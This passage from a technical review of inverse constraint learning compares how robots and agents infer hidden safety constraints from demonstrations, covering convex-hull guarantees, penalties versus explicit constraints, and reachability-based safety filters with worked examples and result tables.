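$$\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j .$$

The new policy is therefore safe, even though the learner does not know the costs, limits or rewards. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrated points, which on a plane is the shape a rubber band would make around them.

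For example, let $x$ be the average number of steps per delivery that a robot takes on a wet floor, and $y$ the average number it takes within a metre of a person, both without discounting. Three safe demonstrators have the points (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). The point (2, 2) is halfway between the last two, so any policy with those averages is safe. If the hidden rule were $2x+y\le7$, the value of $2x+y$ would be 0, 7 and 5 for the demonstrators and 6 for the new policy.

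The hull is a triangle, which three limits describe:

$$x+y\le4,\qquad x\le3y,\qquad y\le3x.$$

An engineer can give these limits and any new task reward to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. Lindner and colleagues call the method CoCoRL. Later work applies the same mixture idea to language models.

The triangle also leaves out a lot of behaviour that may be safe. All three demonstrators would satisfy either a limit of 3 on each feature or a limit of 4 on their sum, but a policy at (3, 3) would satisfy only the first. The point (2, 0) is also outside the triangle, even though it involves fewer wet steps and fewer close passes than the safe point (3, 1), because the method doesn't assume that less exposure is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that without such assumptions no larger set would be guaranteed safe, because the true limits might be exactly those of the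 hull.

If the demonstrators are optimal for rewards that are also weighted sums of the features, the learner can also identify some unsafe policies. Suppose (5, 1) were safe. The demonstrated point (3, 1) would then be inside the triangle with corners (5, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 0). A weighted sum can't have its highest value strictly inside a triangle unless all three corners tie, so the demonstrator would have had a better option at one of the corners. Apart from such ties, (5, 1) must be unsafe. The points (3, 3) and (2, 0) remain undecided, and Lindner and colleagues suggest a learner could ask for demonstrations in this region.

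The guarantee assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose that wet floors and people are each harmless alone, but the robot must never pass a person on a wet floor. This cost is the product of the two features. All three demonstrators may have kept the two apart, while a new policy at (2, 2) takes both its wet steps right beside a person. The feature averages are the same whether or not the steps coincide. To capture the rule, an engineer would have to suspect it beforehand and add "wet and near a person" as a third feature.

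Lindner and colleagues state the guarantee for unchanged dynamics, but the algebra also holds in a new environment if the same limits on the same features describe safety there and the learner measures its feature totals again. This guarantee doesn't cover a copied policy, whose feature totals may change with the dynamics. The learner also has to estimate the demonstrators' totals from a limited number of runs, so the limits hold only approximately and with high probability.

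### Tests on new goals and a new turn

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They changed the goals after learning and repeated the test with 100 random seeds. CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. None of the three comparison methods, which learn penalties through inverse reinforcement learning, was reliably safe, including one that was given every demonstrator's true reward.

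A much simpler baseline did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the new goals. It stored the demonstrators' policies and replayed whichever scored highest on the new reward. The two tied because the features in this test were the visits to each individual cell and action, so CoCoRL could only mix the demonstrators' policies, and no mixture scores higher than the best single policy.

The driving test shows how coarser features can help. In a simulated four-way intersection, the demonstrators turned left or right, each with their own preferences about speed and heading, and the new task was to drive straight on. The learner described behaviour by four features: speeding, driving too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. The true limits allowed speeding and driving too close in up to 20% of steps, collisions in up to 5% and leaving the road in up to 10%, so a policy that counted as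 safe could still crash occasionally.

CoCoRL's policy drove straight within the limits, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. Replaying the stored policies did much worse, because none of them went straight. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but did not keep to the speed and distance limits. They broke the constraints more often on the new task than on the old ones, probably because the learned penalty was the wrong size relative to the new task's reward.

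CoCoRL's safety record is partly due to a default controller that stopped the car before the intersection and earned no reward. The car used this controller when the optimiser could not find a policy in the learned set of permitted policies, which sometimes happened when that set was small. Every policy the optimiser did find in the set was within the true limits.

### Going further or staying within the examples

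Kim and colleagues praise CoCoRL for not needing the reward, but object that a learner forced to replay demonstrated behaviour cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. The grid results support this objection. The intersection results suggest it is too strong when a few features capture what matters for safety, because many new routes can then have the same feature totals as the demonstrated ones.

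The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose again that cell v is a stairwell and that no demonstrated task made it worth entering. Kim and colleagues' network may mark v as allowed, depending on how it extrapolates from other cells, and a later task could send the robot down the stairs. CoCoRL with one feature per cell would keep the robot out of v permanently, even if v were harmless. With only wetness and distance to people as features, CoCoRL would allow v, since a dry, empty stairwell adds nothing to either total. Its guarantee would not apply in that case, because the true constraint depends on a feature the engineer left out.

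Varying the tasks also does not remove preferences that all the demonstrators share. If they all walk around the noisy carpet on every errand, Kim and colleagues' method will find the same unexplained detour in every task and be more likely to treat the carpet as forbidden. CoCoRL would not infer that the carpet is dangerous, but it would still keep the robot off it if the carpet had its own feature, because no mixture of the demonstrations would include carpet steps. Which method is preferable depends on how harmful each error would be. Staying within the examples is easier to defend for a robot near a stairwell, but for a delivery robot on a flat floor, avoiding safe areas unnecessarily may be the bigger problem.

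### Demonstrators with different preferences

Kim and colleagues know which task each demonstration belongs to. In recordings from a public road, nobody has labelled the drivers as hurried or fond of scenery. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn the groups, their preferences and the shared constraint together. If there are $K$ types of demonstrator, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ that obeys the constraint set $C$ is

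$$P(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z(C,R_k)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of type $k$ and $R_k$ is that type's reward. Each term is Scobee and Sastry's likelihood model for one type.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type. In the second step, it uses these estimates to update the types' shares and rewards, and it adds forbidden cells greedily, as Scobee and Sastry do. It chooses the cell that most increases the joint likelihood of all the demonstrations.

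Shah and colleagues tested it on a 6-by-6 grid with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and forbidden water. One type of demonstrator preferred grass and the other preferred rocks. The learner received 10 trajectories from each type, shuffled together without labels. It correctly marked the water as forbidden. Two types of demonstrator can visit more of the grid than one, but the learner still wrongly marked several of the harmless cells that neither type had visited.

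The stopping rule may make this worse. As Shah and colleagues write it, the algorithm stops when the next cell would raise the total log-likelihood by less than a fixed threshold. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's rule, this one depends on the number of demonstrations, so extra recordings of the same routes could add more false constraints.

People can also reveal shared safety rules by choosing between recordings. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider users who each compare pairs of trajectories. The users have different goals but all reject unsafe behaviour. The model gives each user $z$ the reward

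$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where the shared part is a penalty of $-M$ for an unsafe step and zero otherwise. The obvious approach is to fit one reward model to everybody's choices and add it to the reward for a new task.

Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, such a model ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if $M$ is more than twice the largest total reward that a user's personal goals could contribute. Suppose trajectories have 10 steps and personal rewards are between −1 and 1 per step. A safe trajectory scores at least −10 for every user, and an unsafe one scores at most $10-M$. If $M$ is above 20, all users agree that the safe one is better.

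Unfortunately, the model also learns what the majority wants. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking is identical to that group's ranking. The threshold depends on how far apart the group ranks the trajectories that users disagree about. With 100 trajectories, a share above 66% is enough if at least 50 others rank between the two members of every disputed pair, but the share would have to exceed 99% if there were none in between.

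To check this, they trained reward models on data in which the majority supplied ten times as many comparisons as the other users. In one environment, most users wanted the agent to stand still and the rest wanted it to move at a speed of 5, while everyone wanted it to avoid certain regions. In the other, a HalfCheetah robot had to respect speed limits, and most users preferred it to run forwards. Both models scored safe behaviour above unsafe, but also gave too much reward to the majority's favourite behaviour. An agent with a new goal would then be pulled towards the majority's old goal. The result also depends heavily on how the engineer weights the learned reward against the reward for the new goal.

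Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. They train a set of low-level skills from the users' choices, each reflecting a different preference, and a high-level policy that selects among the skills to maximise only the new task reward. They report far lower safety costs than from optimising the task reward directly, and task performance comparable to that of methods given the true safety signal. The approach was also much less sensitive to unequal numbers of comparisons.

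The reasoning resembles the mixture argument, since both methods build new behaviour from behaviour that people have accepted. But Lindner and colleagues' proof covers policies whose feature totals are averages of the demonstrated ones, and switching skills partway through a run can produce quite different totals. For example, the skills of driving fast on a straight road and turning sharply at low speed may each be safe, but switching from the first to the second just before a bend is unsafe.

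## Whether a constraint must be kept apart from the reward

Most of the methods so far train a policy under the current constraint in every round, which is slow and sometimes unstable. A simpler option is to add a learned penalty, called a reward correction, to the task reward and train an ordinary policy on the sum. A reward correction can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on the original task as well as a constraint can, but the two may lead to different behaviour on a new task.

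### Reducing the problem to inverse reinforcement learning

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from Kim and colleagues' game between the policy and the constraint. In full, the learner has to solve

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J^{\pi_E}(r-\lambda c)-J^{\pi}(r-\lambda c)\big].$$

The policy receives the task reward minus a penalty $\lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight on the cost $c$. Each of these three problems depends on the solutions to the others, which makes training difficult.

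Hugessen and colleagues observe that the multiplier is often redundant, because only its product with the cost affects the policy. Suppose that whenever the family $\mathcal F$ contains a cost function, it also contains every non-negative multiple of it. The learner can then fix $\lambda$ at 1 without losing any options, which leaves

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J^{\pi_E}(r-c)-J^{\pi}(r-c)\big].$$

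Apart from the known reward $r$, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so researchers can use existing algorithms, including ones that learn entirely from recorded data. Hugessen and colleagues also prove that any solution of the inverse reinforcement learning problem solves the original one if rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features and the set of policies is compact.

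The scaling condition excludes networks whose output lies between 0 and 1, such as the 2021 constraint network. It also conflicts with Kim and colleagues' guarantees, which require bounded cost functions, although Hugessen and colleagues point out that these guarantees often don't cover large neural networks anyway. The reduction removes the multiplier but still needs a known task reward. Lin and Brown consider this a general weakness of inverse constraint learning, because someone has to separate the task from safety in advance.

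### How the simpler method performed

Hugessen and colleagues tested a basic version and a version with three changes. The first change replaces hard limits on the learned cost with a mild penalty on any cost assigned to demonstrated steps. The second estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, because the reward stays fixed during training while the cost changes. The third periodically resets the last layer of a network so it can adapt to the new cost.

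The experiments used the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five training runs for each version. Four statistics, including the mean and the median, summarized the combined results for both the reward earned before the first violation and the violation rate. The version with all three changes earned significantly more reward than the maximum entropy method on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. The basic version also had a significantly lower violation rate on three, but its advantage in reward was not always significant.

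The results for individual robots were less clear. In three of the five environments, at least one version earned clearly more reward at a similar violation rate, and in the other two the confidence intervals overlapped. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the HalfCheetah demonstrations contained violations, the improved version earned more reward on average than the maximum entropy method, but the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods had violation rates near zero.

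The new method also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the older ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the algorithm. Hugessen and colleagues tried the maximum entropy method with the new algorithm in six settings, but none worked consistently. They conclude that the simpler approach is competitive, but do not claim it is always better.

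A follow-up post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applies the method to small robot cars on a model road. The task reward was for speed, and the learned penalty was meant to keep the car in the right-hand lane. On a large simulated loop, a car trained with both spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as one trained for speed alone. Two other policies, one trained on a hand-designed reward and one on a reward learned entirely from the demonstrations, kept to the lane better but hardly moved. A car trained in simulation also completed a few laps of a similar physical track, but this test reused a finished policy rather than applying the penalty to a new task.

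### A penalty of 5 and a longer detour

In the charger example, route A takes 4 steps and crosses w, while route B takes 6 steps and avoids it. If each step scores −1 and crossing w carries a penalty of 5, A scores −9 and B scores −6, so the robot takes B. A ban on w gives the same result. On a new errand, the route through w still takes 4 steps, but the route around it takes 14. With the penalty, the robot now crosses w, because −9 is better than −14, whereas the ban would still make it go around.

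| Errand | Score through w, with the penalty | Score around w | Robot with the penalty | Robot with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger, 2-step detour | −9 | −6 | Goes round | Goes round |
| New errand, 10-step detour | −9 | −14 | Crosses w | Goes round |

The charger demonstrations show only that the penalty is above 2, but the new errand requires a penalty above 10. Training may leave the penalty well below 10, because it stops raising the penalty once the learner takes B as consistently as the demonstrator.

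If the water would destroy the robot's electronics, only the ban gives the right behaviour. But suppose the water just makes the wheels slip, and the demonstrator considers this as bad as 5 extra steps. This demonstrator would also take B to the charger but would cross w on the new errand. The ban is then too conservative, because it makes the robot take 10 extra steps to avoid something only as bad as 5.

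*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue for explicit constraints. A robot on a small grid earns 10 for reaching its goal and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.7 per step. The direct route crosses a forbidden cell. With a reward correction of −3 on that cell, entering it is worth 1.9 and going round is worth 2.401, so the robot goes round. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some movements are partly random. Entering the cell is now worth 6.8 and going round only 4.046, so the robot enters. The larger reward would have been enough on its own, since without randomness the robot would enter the cell for any goal reward above about 12.

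### What carries over to a new environment

Yue and colleagues generalize this example. Let $m$ be the amount by which the demonstrator's action outscores the forbidden action in the original environment, after the correction. The robot will choose the forbidden action in a new environment if its value rises by more than $m$ relative to the demonstrator's action and it also outscores every other action. In the charger example, $m$ is 3, and the longer detour improves crossing w by 8 steps relative to going round, so the robot crosses.

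An explicit hard constraint does not have this problem. Yue and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate learned cost keeps the agent away from every action that, in both environments, would earn more than the demonstrator's behaviour. The result covers w, a shortcut that would earn more on both errands, but not v.

The guarantee does not hold for soft constraints. In another of Yue and colleagues' examples, a cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring a discount factor that applies to both. A learned cost of 0.85 is also above the limit, so it correctly rules out the direct route. In the new environment, the robot succeeds in entering the cell only 90% of the time. The learned cost then averages 0.765, which is within the limit, even though the true cost averages 0.9 and still exceeds it.

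A soft constraint still has an advantage over a correction because a change in the task reward does not affect the learned cost. Yue and colleagues showed this on a grid by raising the goal reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The policy trained with the correction became unsafe at 1.6, but the one trained with an explicit cost stayed safe throughout.

A fixed penalty also has trouble producing the behaviour a soft limit requires. The charger robot might be allowed to cross w in one run out of ten, but it will cross every time if the penalty is below 2 and never if it is above 2. At exactly 2 the routes tie, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to cross in one run out of ten rather than nine. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety when the demonstrator follows constraints.

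Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches on four 7-by-7 grids. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the original environments and between 2 and 15 in the new ones, and the share of random moves rose from 5% to 10%. In the new environments, the policies trained with corrections violated the constraints. When policies were trained with explicit costs, violations fell to about zero and rewards approached the demonstrator's.

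This test is somewhat unfair to corrections because the goal stayed in the same place and only its value changed, so an engineer could have multiplied the correction by the same number. A completely new task may not allow such a conversion. In another test, with HalfCheetah, the reward rose by only 10% and the robot's observations became noisy. The correction again failed to prevent violations and the explicit cost transferred better, although this test used only three training runs.

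### The price of an explicit constraint

The correction is easier to learn. Yue and colleagues consider a learner that can choose any state and action, observe a possible next state, and ask what the demonstrator would do. It has to estimate the whole set of corrections or costs that fit, to within an accuracy $\varepsilon$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a largest reward of $R$, the number of samples is at most of the order

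$$\frac{4\gamma^2R^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for a correction},\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for an explicit constraint},$$

ignoring logarithmic terms. The second bound comes from the 2024 analysis by Yue, Li and Liu. It contains an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99.

A constraint learner must also find out which unused actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's, because it has to forbid those. This is hard when an unused action is only slightly better. The number $\sigma$ grows as the smallest nonzero difference in reward shrinks, and when that difference is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

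Both results are upper limits on the samples needed, so they do not prove that explicit constraints always require more. They also measure accuracy in different units, reward in one case and cost in the other. But in the grid and HalfCheetah experiments, the correction reached good performance on the original task sooner.

### When the transferred policy is also near-optimal

Yue and colleagues also ask how much reward an agent loses by using the learned cost in a new environment. They assume that the true constraint stays the same and that the agent gets a small bonus for randomness. Every policy must also visit each permitted state with at least some minimum probability, which holds, for example, if runs can start in any permitted cell. Their proof limits the loss to

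$$\frac{\Big(d\,\sin\theta+\sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\sigma_R}\Big)^2}{2\eta}.$$

Here $d$ is the error in the learned cost, and $\theta$ measures how much the dynamics have changed. The term $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss that the learned cost causes with the new reward under the old dynamics, and $\sigma_R$ and $\eta$ are constants that depend on the problem. If the dynamics stay the same, $\theta$ is zero and only the second term remains. An accurate cost can still keep the loss small when the dynamics change.

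The bound is too loose to use as a practical estimate. With penalised rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1 on the randomness bonus, one factor in $\sigma_R$ is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. Even a tiny $\varepsilon_1$ then gives a huge bound. The theorem is more useful for showing that the accuracy of the cost and the similarity of the two environments matter.

### Learning a penalty and reusing it as a constraint

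Hugessen and colleagues had already claimed that their method loses nothing in transfer. They propose removing the learned penalty from the reward, treating it as a cost, and training the policy for the new task under a limit on that cost, with a new multiplier. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Yue and colleagues' objection applies to adding a correction unchanged to the new reward.

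In the charger example, the engineer would turn the penalty of 5 into a cost of 5 on w and forbid any positive cost. The algorithm would then raise the multiplier until the robot took the 10-step detour. A real network rarely outputs exactly zero for safe cells, so the limit would have to be above zero. If each safe step has a cost of 0.01, a limit of 1 permits the 14-step route, which totals 0.14, and still rules out w. On a 600-step errand, the safe steps alone would total 6, so the engineer would do better to set a limit for each step.

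Neither paper tests this form of reuse, which works only if the correction is a penalty. An unrestricted correction could account for route B by adding a bonus to B's cells, and that bonus would not become a meaningful safety cost. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by pushing the learned costs towards positive values.

### Safe action values without a recovered constraint

SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, learns action values, which estimate how much reward will follow from an action. A second network estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. In outline, each step then counts as

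$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

If the task reward is 1, a state with $\phi=0.9$ counts as 0.89 and one with $\phi=0.1$ counts as −1.97. The algorithm also discourages the value of an unfamiliar state from exceeding that of a similar demonstrated state. Because it scores each step separately, one unfamiliar step doesn't lower the scores for the rest of a run, and the agent can learn to return to familiar states.

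The experiments used four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, each with 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard. The next table gives average reward and safety cost. For the 2021 constraint network, it shows whichever of two settings had the lower safety cost.

| Task | SafeQIL | Constraint network of 2021 | Variational method | No safety training | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
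| Reach a goal | 5.3; 34 | −0.5; 43 | 21.9; 63 | 27.5; 49 | 11.4; 0 |
| Drive in a circle | 27.1; 29 | 8.2; 34 | 26.3; 5 | 58.8; 392 | 24.3; 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8; 70 | −15.8; 146 | −14.1; 35 | 19.5; 299 | 14.1; 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6; 57 | 1.2; 179 | −9.1; 56 | 1.5; 245 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task compared with training on reward alone, but it remained far less safe than the people it learned from. On the last two tasks its reward was also negative. The variational method was much safer than SafeQIL on the circle task and had a lower average cost on the button task. The averages come from only three training runs, and some of the results vary widely. SafeQIL's cost on the button task, for example, had a standard deviation of 73.

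An engineer can't simply reuse SafeQIL's action values for another task, because they already include the reward for the old one. The network $\phi$ is easier to reuse, but it measures familiarity rather than danger. After the charger demonstrations, it would give low scores to v and the dry cells on route A, as well as to w. Using it as a constraint would therefore keep the robot close to its old route.

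### Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

For a single fixed task, a reward correction is usually easier because it needs less computation and can match the demonstrator's behaviour. It also suits harms that the demonstrator weighs against the task, provided the new reward uses the same units. If no route is completely safe, a penalty still lets the robot pick the least harmful one, whereas a hard constraint rules out every route.

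An explicit constraint is safer to reuse when the new task may offer much larger rewards or require much longer detours, and the demonstrator would not accept the harm to gain those rewards or avoid those detours. The constraint still needs a suitable limit, and if it is soft, the learned cost must also be the right size.

Demonstrations with longer detours can help to show whether w is forbidden or only penalized. If the demonstrator crosses w to save 10 steps, w is not forbidden and the penalty is at most 10. If the demonstrator still goes round, either w is forbidden or the penalty is at least 10. No finite detour can prove that w is forbidden, because a large enough penalty would also explain it, but this may not matter for a delivery robot. If the robot's longest detour is 8 steps, it will take the same route under a ban as under a penalty of at least 10.

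## What happens when the dynamics change

An explicit constraint prevents a larger reward from outweighing safety, but it may still be wrong for a different vehicle. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so a careful demonstrator never gets closer than that at full speed. A learner trained only on recordings of these drives will mark the last 10 metres as forbidden. But a car with better brakes could safely enter part of that space at full speed, and a car with worse brakes would have to start slowing before reaching it.

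### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here means that the car has hit the wall. The backward reachable tube also includes every state from which the car can no longer avoid hitting it. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest braking, the car is in the tube when

$$d<\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

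At 10 metres per second, the tube begins 5 metres from the wall for a car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared, 10 metres away for one that brakes at 5, and 20 metres away for one that brakes at 2.5. All three cars have the same failure set because the wall doesn't move, but their tubes differ.

Engineers often calculate tubes with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. This method treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from the failure set and a disturbance, such as wind, pushes it towards that set. The solution gives each state a value $V$, which measures how close the system will come to failure if both sides play as well as they can. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. For the car without disturbance, $V=d-v^2/(2a)$. At a distance of 12 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, $V$ is 2 metres for the car that brakes at 5 metres per second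 squared and −8 metres for the one that brakes at 2.5.

### Why the same demonstrations fit both

Qadri and colleagues prove that a demonstrator who must avoid the failure set behaves exactly like one who must avoid the whole tube. The failure set is part of the tube, so avoiding the tube also avoids failure. A demonstrator who enters the tube will eventually fail, so avoiding failure also requires avoiding the tube. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, and the same policy is best under either rule, whatever the task reward.

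The same argument applies to every set between the two. Banning the demonstrator's car from hitting the wall permits the same driving as also banning it from being within 3 metres of the wall at full speed, so more recordings of that car cannot show which rule applies.

The proof requires that a driver in the tube cannot escape. But the definition of the tube assumes the worst possible disturbance, and a demonstrator who expects only light winds may pass through part of it unharmed. A recording can also end while the car is still heading for the wall. In both cases, the demonstrations would enter the tube without showing a failure.

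### What an ideal learner recovers

That result leaves open which of the equivalent sets an algorithm will return. Qadri and colleagues answer this for an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' game, in which both the learner and the demonstrator get a bonus for acting randomly. The first round works as follows:

1. The learner has no constraint yet, so its randomness takes it to every state with some positive probability.
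2. The demonstrator never enters the tube but visits every state outside it with some positive probability.
3. The constraint player assigns each state a cost that best distinguishes the learner's states from the demonstrator's.

If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are how often the learner and the demonstrator visit state $s$, the best cost is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

A state that both visit equally often gets a cost of 0, and one that the learner visits twice as often gets about 0.69. A state that only the learner visits gets an infinite cost. The states with infinite cost therefore make up exactly the tube, and one round is enough to find it.

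The second step makes the strongest assumption, which is that the demonstrations cover every safe state. Random actions can't take the demonstrator to states that are out of reach from its starting points, and a finite set of recordings will miss rare states. If a safe state occurs in one run out of 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 200 recordings will miss it. If they do, the formula gives that state an infinite cost too. Without full coverage, the proof shows only that the forbidden set contains the tube. The set may also contain any safe state that the demonstrations missed, such as v in the charger example.

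Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of several tasks make the assumption easier to meet because together they cover more of the space, but they would still have to cover every safe state. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) learned a constraint from 150 runs of a robot passing close to an obstacle. The robot could stop instantly, so its tube was just the obstacle, but the learned constraint also marked the region far from the obstacle as unsafe because the demonstrations rarely went there.

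### Two cars and one obstacle

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to reach different goals without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. The car moved forwards at 0.6 by default. An agile version could change this speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. A less agile version had a limit of 0.7 for both. A disturbance could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

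The tubes differ because only the agile car can reverse fast enough to overcome a push towards the obstacle. If it is pointing straight at the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9 against a push of 0.6. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn away, which takes time and space.

The demonstrators were trained policies that knew where the obstacle was. The first version of the study used about 150 demonstrations and the revised version about 200, with different starting points and goals. Qadri and colleagues ran the multi-task algorithm from Kim and colleagues on each car's demonstrations. For comparison, they calculated the true tubes on a grid with eight million cells. Their maps show that the learned constraints resemble the tubes, with a larger forbidden region for the less agile car. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, which were hard to fill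 because each extra task required another full round of reinforcement learning.

They also plotted four classification scores, averaged over three random seeds in the revised version. Accuracy is the share of states that the learner classifies correctly. Precision is the share of states marked unsafe that really are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe states that the learner marks, and F1 combines precision and recall. Qadri and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that the learner approximates the tube, but according to their caption, the scores compare the learner's output with the failure set. A learner that found the less agile car's tube perfectly would lose precision on that comparison, because much of the tube lies outside the obstacle. The maps are therefore better evidence than the scores, although they cover only one obstacle and a three-dimensional state.

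The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. According to Qadri and colleagues, most earlier studies used similarly agile systems, so the algorithms appeared to recover the failure set itself. The Ant transfer test is an example, since its robots could stop or turn close to the boundary.

### Using the tube as a safety filter

Learning the tube is an advantage if the vehicle stays the same, because the tube directly shows when to brake, which the wall's location alone does not. Yang and Sibai use the tube to build safety filters like those in Nguyen and colleagues' robot teams. They rely on Qadri and colleagues' theorem and on a standard result that the states outside the tube form the largest region in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely.

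Their filter uses a control barrier function $B(s)$, which is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary. The filter picks the action closest to the original one that satisfies

$$\dot B+\alpha B\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. With $\alpha=0.5$, $B$ may fall at a rate of up to 2 when it equals 4, but may not fall at all when it reaches 0. The system can therefore approach the boundary but cannot cross it.

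The method needs safe demonstrations, the equations of the dynamics and a task controller that ignores safety. It runs this controller from random starting points, uses the current learned constraint to label the states visited, and trains a neural network for $B$ on those labels. It then runs the controller with the filter, compares the results with the demonstrations, and updates the constraint. In the main experiments, Yang and Sibai saved time by training $B$ only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they searched a grid of actions for those that would not break the constraint at the next time step, and picked the one closest to the controller's action.

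The table gives collision and success rates in percent. The second method had the true safety labels. The third, ROCBF, marks the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

| System | Learned constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0; 80.6 | 0; 86.2 | 0; 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2; 99.8 | 0.6; 99.4 | 5.0; 95.0 |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8; 97.6 | 0.3; 99.6 | 69.3; 6.4 |
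| Quadrotor | 17.1; 77.2 | 1.5; 98.0 | 75.0; 0 |

On the pendulum and the car, the filter worked almost as well with the learned constraint as with true labels, but the quadrotor still crashed in about one run out of six. The shortcut caused some of these crashes. When Yang and Sibai retrained $B$ in every round, collisions fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer. The results also depend strongly on the score threshold for classifying a state as unsafe, which they set separately for each system at between 0.3 and 0.6. Each filter ran on the same dynamics as its demonstrations, so the experiment did not test transfer.

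### The same rule with better and worse brakes

If an engineer learns the tube from the car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared and applies it to the other two cars, they must keep $d\ge v^2/10$ at every speed, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second. The result depends on whether each car waits until it reaches this limit to brake or plans ahead.

| Braking (m/s²) | Correct limit at 10 m/s | If the car brakes only at the 10 m limit | Latest braking point if it plans ahead |
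|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 m | Safe | 10 m |
| 5 | 10 m | Stops at the wall | 10 m |
| 2.5 | 20 m | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | 20 m |

The car with the best brakes is too cautious because it has to slow down as gently as the demonstrator. It takes 2 seconds to reach the wall and stop, but could do so in 1.5 seconds by braking later.

The car with the worst brakes crashes if it waits for the limit, but not if it plans with its own brakes. Suppose it starts braking $D$ metres from the wall. After another $x$ metres, its squared speed is $100-5x$, so the rule requires

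$$D-x\ge\frac{100-5x}{10},\qquad\text{or}\qquad D\ge 10+\frac{x}{2}.$$

The car needs 20 metres to stop, so the condition is strictest at $x=20$, where it gives $D\ge20$. This is the same limit the car would have learned from demonstrations with its own brakes.

A filter like the one in Yang and Sibai's shortcut checks the constraint only at the next time step, often 0.1 seconds later, by which time the car has travelled 1 metre. It would therefore first intervene about 11 metres from the wall, which is early enough for the demonstrator's car but 9 metres too late for the car with the worst brakes.

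Qadri and colleagues draw different conclusions in the two versions of their study about transferring a constraint from an agile vehicle to a less agile one. In the first version, they warn that the less agile robot will probably enter the failure set while it searches for a policy, because the transferred constraint is too small. In the revised version, they conclude that a policy that satisfies the transferred constraint for the whole run will be about as good as one trained with the less agile vehicle's own tube. Both claims can be true, because the first is about training and the second is about a finished policy. Neither version reports an experiment in which one car uses the other's constraint.

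The revised version also claims that transfer from a moderately agile system to a less agile one makes the new system over-conservative. The braking example contradicts this, since planning gives exactly 20 metres. The claim seems to fail whenever the less agile car can do only some of what the other car can do, because the other car's tube then lies inside the less agile car's tube. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile car can avoid failure forever without entering its own tube, and therefore without entering the smaller borrowed one. The borrowed constraint therefore doesn't rule out any state that the less agile car could safely use.

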